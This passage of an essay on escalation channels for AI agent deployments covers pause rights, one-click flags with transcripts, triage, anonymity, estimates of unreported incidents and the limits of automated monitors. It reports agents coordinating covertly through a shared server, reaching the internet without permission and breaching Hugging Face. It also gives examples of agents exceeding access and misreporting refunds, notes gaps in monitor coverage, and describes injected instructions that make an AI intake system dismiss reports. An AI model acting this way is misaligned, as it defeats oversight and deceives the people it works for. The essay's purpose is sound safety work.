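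Developers have a legitimate reason to protect trade secrets, since a report about a model's weaknesses could help a competitor or an attacker. This mainly justifies controlling who receives a report. A contractor who writes confidentially to the attorney general needn't reveal any more to competitors than an employee would. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, and legislators could extend both the exemption and the law's protection to contractors.

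Extending these laws to every kind of agent misbehavior is harder to justify. A state office has little reason to investigate three refunds, and a shop that had to report each one might stop looking for them. But legislators could protect the worker from retaliation for telling the shop without requiring anyone to tell the state. The shop would still decide what to do, and the worker wouldn't have to identify a broken law before mentioning the refunds.

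## How to build an escalation channel for an AI deployment

AI laws leave problems such as the hidden refunds to the deployer, so each deployer has to build its own escalation channel, which takes an operator's concern to someone with the duty and power to act on it. Researchers have tested parts of such a channel in hospitals, factories and offices, but apparently nobody has tested a complete one with operators of AI agents.

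OpenAI's experience before the Hugging Face breach is a useful check on any design, because staff noticed early signs and the company still reacted too late. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on May 12, 2026, an agent in training left a note on an internal software server asking other agents for a missing file. Agents that should have worked separately began to use the server as a message board. In late May an internal team saw some of this, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert about the message board on June 27, but on-call staff decided that the test could continue. The leaders who handled an outage on the same server in early July did not know the message board existed, and on July 11 the agents broke into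 Hugging Face.

### Stopping the agent

Every operator should have the authority to stop the AI agent, with a pause button on the screen where they already work and a promise that nobody will suffer for a mistaken halt. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025), in *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, point out that detecting a problem is of limited value when nobody is allowed to pause the system, and they recommend explicit protection for people who slow down work to raise a safety concern. Theirs is an opinion article. Better evidence comes from Toyota's andon cord and from studies of stopping work in dangerous industries, and it is moderately strong, though it comes from physical work. It suggests that a written right to stop achieves little unless someone comes to help.

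People also need a rule for when they are unsure. OpenAI's on-call staff evidently could have stopped the test on June 27. Under the company's new rules, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so a responder who is still unsure by then doesn't have to justify stopping the agent.

This rule would be excessive for an agent that arranges meetings, which an operator could restart after a quick look. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* suggests matching controls to the stakes of an agent's actions, how easily someone can reverse them, and what the agent's design lets it do. An agent that pays suppliers or deletes records should stay paused until someone other than the operator has ruled out a problem, because its actions are hard to undo.

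Pausing an agent can also cause harm. If an agent stops after paying 200 of 500 invoices, it may pay some of those 200 again when it restarts. The people who set up the agent should decide in advance where it can safely stop. The promise not to penalize people for pausing an agent also needs an exception for someone who keeps pausing a rival team's agent out of spite, though such cases are probably rare.

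### A flag with the transcript attached

Operators should be able to report in one step, by pressing a button beside the agent's output that automatically attaches the transcript. Anthropic already collects reports from its staff through a thumbs-down button. Given the earlier inequality, saving effort is unlikely to persuade a frightened operator, but the transcript helps people who believe they need solid data before they speak up. The operator doesn't have to prove anything or decide whether the agent made an honest mistake.

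Any text box should be optional, because a compulsory explanation would probably deter some people from reporting. *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (Tamme and Levin, 2026) describes a consulting firm where only about 19 percent of weekly team surveys contained a written comment. This is weak evidence, since many of the consultants may have had nothing to add.

A transcript of the last exchange is often not enough, because an agent's misbehavior can develop over many steps. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) used advice from 23 experts to work out what a report about a compromised agent should contain. Their suggestions include the messages and tool calls, what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, how much autonomy it had, and which tasks it passed to other agents. They focused on attacks, but note that the same description could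 help with other incidents.

The software should save these records as soon as the operator presses the button. EU law requires certain logs to be kept for six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a slow attack may go unrecognised for longer than that. The law also doesn't specify which details of tool calls or memory the logs must include.

### What to report

"Report serious concerns" is a poor instruction because it makes the operator decide what is serious. Li and Zhao make a similar point about telling an AI system to pass "complex cases" to a person, which leaves "complex" undefined. Plain examples are easier to use, and METR's catalogue of incidents is a good place to find more:

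| Report it if the agent | For example |
|---|---|
| Did something nobody asked for, even if it helped | It posted an answer on a company forum |
| Used access that the task didn't need | It opened personnel files to write a job advertisement |
| Went past a limit | It published results on a site that its instructions ruled out |
| Gave a false account of its work | It paid a refund and recorded the amount as zero |
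| Did something odd but harmless | It left a note for another agent |

The last row is for cases like the May 12 note. Asking for a missing file did no damage, and an operator who saw the note might have found it funny. Most odd notes turn out not to matter, and this one looks important mainly in hindsight. An operator can't tell which oddities matter, but someone who receives reports from the whole company may notice that three teams have seen the same thing.

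Research on implicit voice theories supports telling people that they don't need proof to report a problem. It doesn't show that a list of examples increases reports, so a company should check whether its own list does.

### Who reads the flags

The people who triage flags should not have a budget, reputation or bonus that depends on the deployment's success. Experiments on managers' reactions to criticism are fairly strong evidence for keeping decisions about flags away from an insecure or invested manager. There is less evidence that outsiders do better. Auditors of software projects sometimes set off a cycle of distrust, so triage staff need to understand the work and avoid grading the people who report.

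They also need access to the logs and the power to keep an agent paused. Liu and colleagues warn that a team is fragile if every difficult case goes to the same specialist, so at least two people should be able to do the job. A small firm could ask someone in another department to do it.

Triage staff should keep operators' flags and automated alerts in one searchable list. The team that saw the message board in May, the staff who answered the alert in June and the leaders who handled the outage in July each knew part of what had happened. Searching such a list for the server's name could have connected what they knew. The Post Office's helpline also left related reports unconnected.

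Many operators will want to tell their manager first, and often they should. But the flag should go to triage at the same time, so the manager can add an explanation and can't stop it. If triage doesn't answer by the deadline, the software should forward the flag to a named senior person outside both teams, so the operator doesn't have to decide whether to bypass anyone.

The best evidence that people need a second route for raising concerns is the US hospital survey in which many worried staff hadn't known whom else to contact. This evidence is only moderate because the survey had a low response rate, and it doesn't show that a second route produces results. Colleen Taylor emailed the head of her department about Robodebt, but this did not stop the scheme. The senior person therefore needs a duty to respond to concerns as well as a way to receive them.

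### Replies and published outcomes

An operator who files a report should get confirmation of receipt at once, a reply from a person within two working days, and a decision within 30 days or an explanation for the delay. These are roughly the times OpenAI sets itself for misconduct reports. In a large body of survey research, people who believe that speaking up has an effect do it more, but nobody has shown that replying within two days works better than replying within five.

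The speed of the reply may also affect whether the organisation acts on a report. Tamme and Levin cite a study by Romney and colleagues of 555 occasions on which employees spoke up. Organisations implemented what employees raised in 83.1 percent of the cases that got an urgent response, compared with 71.1 percent on average. Managers may have responded faster to problems they already meant to fix, so this is only weak evidence that quick replies help.

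Even a reply that rejects the operator's concern, such as "The agent is allowed to read that folder, and here is why", shows the operator that someone looked into it and helps them judge the next case.

Each month, the company should tell all operators what people reported, what it changed, and what it decided to leave alone. Operators who have seen only a few colleagues' reports can easily misjudge how often reporting works, and a published list would give them all the same, more accurate picture. This argument is plausible but indirect, though NASA's newsletter has done something similar for pilots for decades. Publishing outcomes could backfire at a company that almost never acts, because operators would learn that they had been right to stay silent.

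### Contractors and the developer

Contractors should have the same button, and their flags should go to the deployer's triage team without passing through a staffing firm. The contract should state that using the channel doesn't breach confidentiality, and the company should pay for the time it takes. If a manager wants to end a contractor's assignment within six months of a report, someone outside the project should first check the reason. The gaps in the law are a good reason to adopt these protections, but there seems to be no direct evidence of how much the protections increase reporting.

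Companies have reason to limit what contractors can see. In April 2026, according to ai.rud.is, contractors at data-labeling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, including one that was not generally available. Flagging a problem need not give anyone more access, because the contractor sends what is already on the screen and triage staff retrieve the rest.

Some problems also need a path to the developer, because a deployer can take away an agent's access to payroll but can't retrain the model. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts for *FLARE-AI*. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know which reporting routes existed. The forms required from four to about 20 pieces of information, but to identify the system, most had a field only for the model's name or left other details to free text. Developers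 said they also needed the version, the product the person had used to reach the model, and the location.

The deployer's software can fill in these details, which an operator may not know. A member of the triage team should then remove customers' data, send the report and pass on the developer's answer. FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built, has six required fields and can send one report to several organisations. This is useful when an agent combines one company's model with another's software, because there is little evidence that developers share such reports with competitors. Security researchers helped improve early versions, but the tool's effect on reporting rates is still unknown.

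### Attached records and anonymity

An attached transcript makes a report much easier to check, but it usually reveals who sent the report. Even without a name, a manager may be able to guess from the time and the wording of the instructions. Only three of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed allowed anonymous reports.

A company can offer more than one arrangement:

| | Can triage check the log? | Can someone reply? | Could a manager identify the operator? |
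|---|---|---|---|
| **Named flag** | Yes | Yes | Easily |
| **Confidential flag, with the name stored separately** | Yes | Yes | Only with access to the transcript or a good guess |
| **Anonymous message without a transcript** | Only if it contains enough detail to find the log | Yes, through a case number | Sometimes, from the details |
| **Survey that switches some answers** | No | No | Not with certainty |

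A confidential flag is probably the best default. Triage staff would see the transcript and a case number, and one person outside management would hold the list matching case numbers to names. The operator's manager would get a summary. Li and Zhao warn that lasting records of who was involved in a failure can make people less candid, so the company should delete the operator's entry from the list once it has closed the case and checked for retaliation.

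The company shouldn't promise anonymity to operators who use the button if the transcript makes that impossible. The experiment with Bangladeshi factory workers is strong evidence that promising confidentiality doesn't reassure everyone, but fear of a violent supervisor is very different from fear of looking careless with an agent, so the effect among operators could be much smaller. The company could still run a survey with switched answers alongside the button, perhaps twice a year.

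Transcripts also contain customers' details, passwords and trade secrets. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warned that reports could leak data and that attackers could target the reporting system itself. A collection of an organisation's worst agent failures would be useful to an intruder, so only the triage team should be able to open the full records.

### Should an AI system take the reports?

An AI system could answer an operator at 3 a.m., ask a follow-up question and notice that two reports describe the same fault. Tamme and Levin argue that listening to employees normally both collects information and shows them that someone values what they have to say. An AI listener might collect more information but weaken employees' sense of being heard.

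The February 2026 paper is a plan to test this with about 2,000 consultants over three to six months, and it has no results. One group would have no structured way to speak up, another would have surveys led by people, and the third would have a weekly conversation with an AI agent. The trial would also measure suggestions, well-being and job performance, so even a clear result would not show whether people report misbehavior to an AI system.

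The tests by Wu and colleagues are more informative about what AI models can do. In some of them, a scripted teammate who holds a key fact becomes upset and withdraws. The flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed only 45 percent of these tests, compared with an average of about 88 percent when the teammate was calm but didn't realise the fact mattered. An operator who has just watched an agent delete a week's work may resemble the upset teammate more than the calm one, although a script is a poor substitute for a person.

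The same models reported a teammate's misconduct in practically every test, which suggests they would rarely suppress a report. Smaller models did worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 86 percent of the misconduct tests, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, passed only 38 percent. A company that saves money by using a small model for intake could lose reports.

Another danger is that an attacker may have slipped instructions into material the agent read. The transcript will contain those instructions, and an AI system that reads it might follow them, for example by marking the report as harmless.

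For now, a person should take reports, with an AI system helping to fill in technical details, suggest one optional question and group similar cases. A named person should decide what to do, write the reply and be the only one who can close the case. This is a cautious judgment based on indirect evidence. A good result from the consulting trial would be a reason to give AI a larger role.

### How much work triage takes

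Suppose a company's agents carry out 50,000 tasks a week and misbehave in one of every 1,000, or 50 a week. If operators notice 60 percent of these incidents and report 20 percent of the ones they notice, the company receives six reports a week. If the channel raises that reporting rate to 60 percent, the company receives 18.

Operators will also flag things that turn out to be fine. Suppose there are 90 such false flags a week at the higher rate and 30 at the lower one, and that sorting any flag takes ten minutes:

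| | 20% reporting | 60% reporting |
|---|---|---|
| **Incidents** | 50 | 50 |
| **Noticed** | 30 | 30 |
| **Reported** | 6 | 18 |
| **False flags** | 30 | 90 |
| **Hours of triage** | 6 | 18 |

The company spends 12 more hours and learns about 12 more incidents, or about one hour per additional incident. Eighteen hours is roughly half of one person's work week. A two-minute reply to each of the 108 flags would add 3.6 hours. Investigating the real incidents would take longer still, but the company presumably wants to do that work.

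Asking for "odd but harmless" behavior could increase the number of false flags. If false flags tripled to 270, triaging all 288 flags at ten minutes each would take 48 hours. Giving every flag a two-minute first look would take 9.6 hours, and fully reading 60 of them would bring the total to just under 20. A hurried reviewer could discard a real incident, as Anthropic's reviewers sometimes did, so someone should recheck a sample of the discarded flags.

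Even at the higher reporting rate, the company doesn't hear about 32 of the 50 incidents. Operators noticed 12 of those but didn't report them, and they missed the other 20. If operators noticed 90 percent of incidents, perhaps with the help of a better screen, the company would get 27 reports. It would get only nine if they still reported just 20 percent of what they noticed.

### Estimating what everyone missed

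A real company doesn't know how many incidents there were, but it can estimate the number if it has two separate ways of finding them. Ecologists developed this method to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose that over several months operators report 40 confirmed incidents, automated monitors flag 120, and 30 appear on both lists. Operators therefore reported 30 of the 120 incidents that the monitors found, or 25 percent. If they also reported 25 percent of all incidents, then their 40 reports are a quarter of the total:

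estimated total = 40 × 120 / 30 = 160

The two lists together contain 40 + 120 − 30 = 130 different incidents, so about 30 are on neither list. Chance alone could put the total between about 135 and 185. Before making the estimate, triage staff have to confirm the incidents and match them correctly. If they miss that a report and an alert describe the same event, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

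The calculation assumes independence, which means that an incident the monitors catch is no more likely than any other to prompt a report. This is often false, because some incidents are obvious to everybody. Suppose that there were really 400 incidents, 100 of them obvious and 300 subtle:

| | Incidents | Operators report | Monitors flag | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Obvious** | 100 | 35 | 84 | about 29 |
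| **Subtle** | 300 | 5 | 36 | about 1 |
| **Total** | 400 | 40 | 120 | 30 |

The company would see the same three numbers, 40, 120 and 30, and would again estimate 160 incidents in total. But 270 incidents would be on neither list, nine times as many as the company thought. Operators and monitors found the same obvious cases, so the large overlap made both look more thorough than they were.

OpenAI's comparison of its monitor with employees' reports is an extreme case. The monitor had flagged everything that employees reported, so the overlap equals the number of reports. However many reports there were, the formula gives a total equal to the monitor's count, which implies that the monitor missed nothing. This would be true only if employees had reported a fair sample of all misbehavior.

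The estimate can also be too high. If operators see that the monitor has flagged an incident and decide not to report it themselves, the overlap shrinks. With 40 reports, 120 alerts and an overlap of only ten, the estimate would be 480 incidents. The company can limit this problem by hiding alerts from operators for a day, except when someone needs to act at once.

Estimating the numbers of obvious and subtle incidents separately would help, but an overlap of one or two cases makes the estimate for subtle incidents very unreliable. When people report mainly obvious cases, it is safer to read 160 as "probably at least 160".

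### Planted incidents

A company can plant incidents itself instead of relying on two overlapping lists, since it then knows how many there were. Suppose it has agents commit 100 harmless violations over three months, such as opening a decoy file, and operators report 36. The reporting rate is 36 percent, with a margin of about nine percentage points. If operators also report 18 real incidents a week, the company can estimate that 18 / 0.36 = 50 occur each week, or between 40 and 67 given the margin.

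Testing with planted incidents works only if they are about as easy to notice and report as real ones. An obvious decoy, such as a file called "secret passwords", would make operators look more alert than they are. The company should base the tests on incidents it discovered late, because these are more likely to resemble what people miss.

Planted incidents can damage trust. An operator who spends an hour worrying about a fake data breach may feel that the company set a trap. If 200 operators share 100 tests over three months, up to half will encounter one, and the rest will hear about it. Operators may also start to dismiss real incidents as "probably another test". The size of these harms is uncertain, but a tester who humiliates even one person could easily cause more silence than the test measures.

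The company should therefore announce the test programme before it starts, but not the dates of the tests. It should tell operators within an hour that an incident was planted, keep tests away from live customer records, and never use the results in anyone's performance review. Managers should see results only for large groups. The company can simply tell operators to flag an incident even if they think it might be a test.

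Liu and colleagues suggest a gentler alternative, practice exercises that people know contain plausible errors. These are unlikely to make anyone feel trapped, but people who know there are errors to find will look harder than usual. The exercises are therefore better for teaching operators to use the channel than for measuring how often they use it.

### If the monitors are good enough

A company might reasonably prefer to spend this money on better automated monitors. Boredom and fear of the boss don't affect them, and developers are quickly expanding their use. Anthropic has extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. OpenAI now requires monitors to read the written reasoning of its more capable models in all training and tests that involve tools. It found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents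 breached Hugging Face, although it judged this with hindsight.

But the monitors were not running on those tests. Gaps like this are hard to see from inside the monitoring system. ai.rud.is describes how one of Anthropic's monitors read only 0.2 percent of some internal traffic, and the cybersecurity incidents that led the company to raise its risk rating occurred in that traffic. The biology classifier that was off for eleven months had also stopped recording what it would have flagged, so no record showed that anything was wrong. An operator may notice a problem where nobody thought to monitor.

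With only a better monitor, OpenAI's on-call staff in June still would not have known what their colleagues had seen in May. If they had known, they might have stopped the test.

Operators also know what they asked for. A monitor can show that an agent sent a file to a supplier, but the operator may be the only one who knows it was the wrong supplier.

Still, operators' reports become less valuable as monitors improve. In the earlier example, a monitor that caught 90 percent of the 50 weekly incidents would miss five. Operators who notice 60 percent and report 60 percent of those would report 1.8 of the five, or about 94 a year. With 18 hours of triage a week, finding each of these would take ten hours. It would take longer if the incidents the monitor missed were also harder for people to notice.

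Ten hours is worth spending if the agent can delete a database or pay the wrong supplier, but hard to justify if it only drafts meeting notes. A company can reduce the time by letting software close flags about problems the monitor has already caught, since these need only a reply. The triage team would then spend most of its time on flags that don't match anything the monitor caught, and could use the real incidents among them to improve the monitor.
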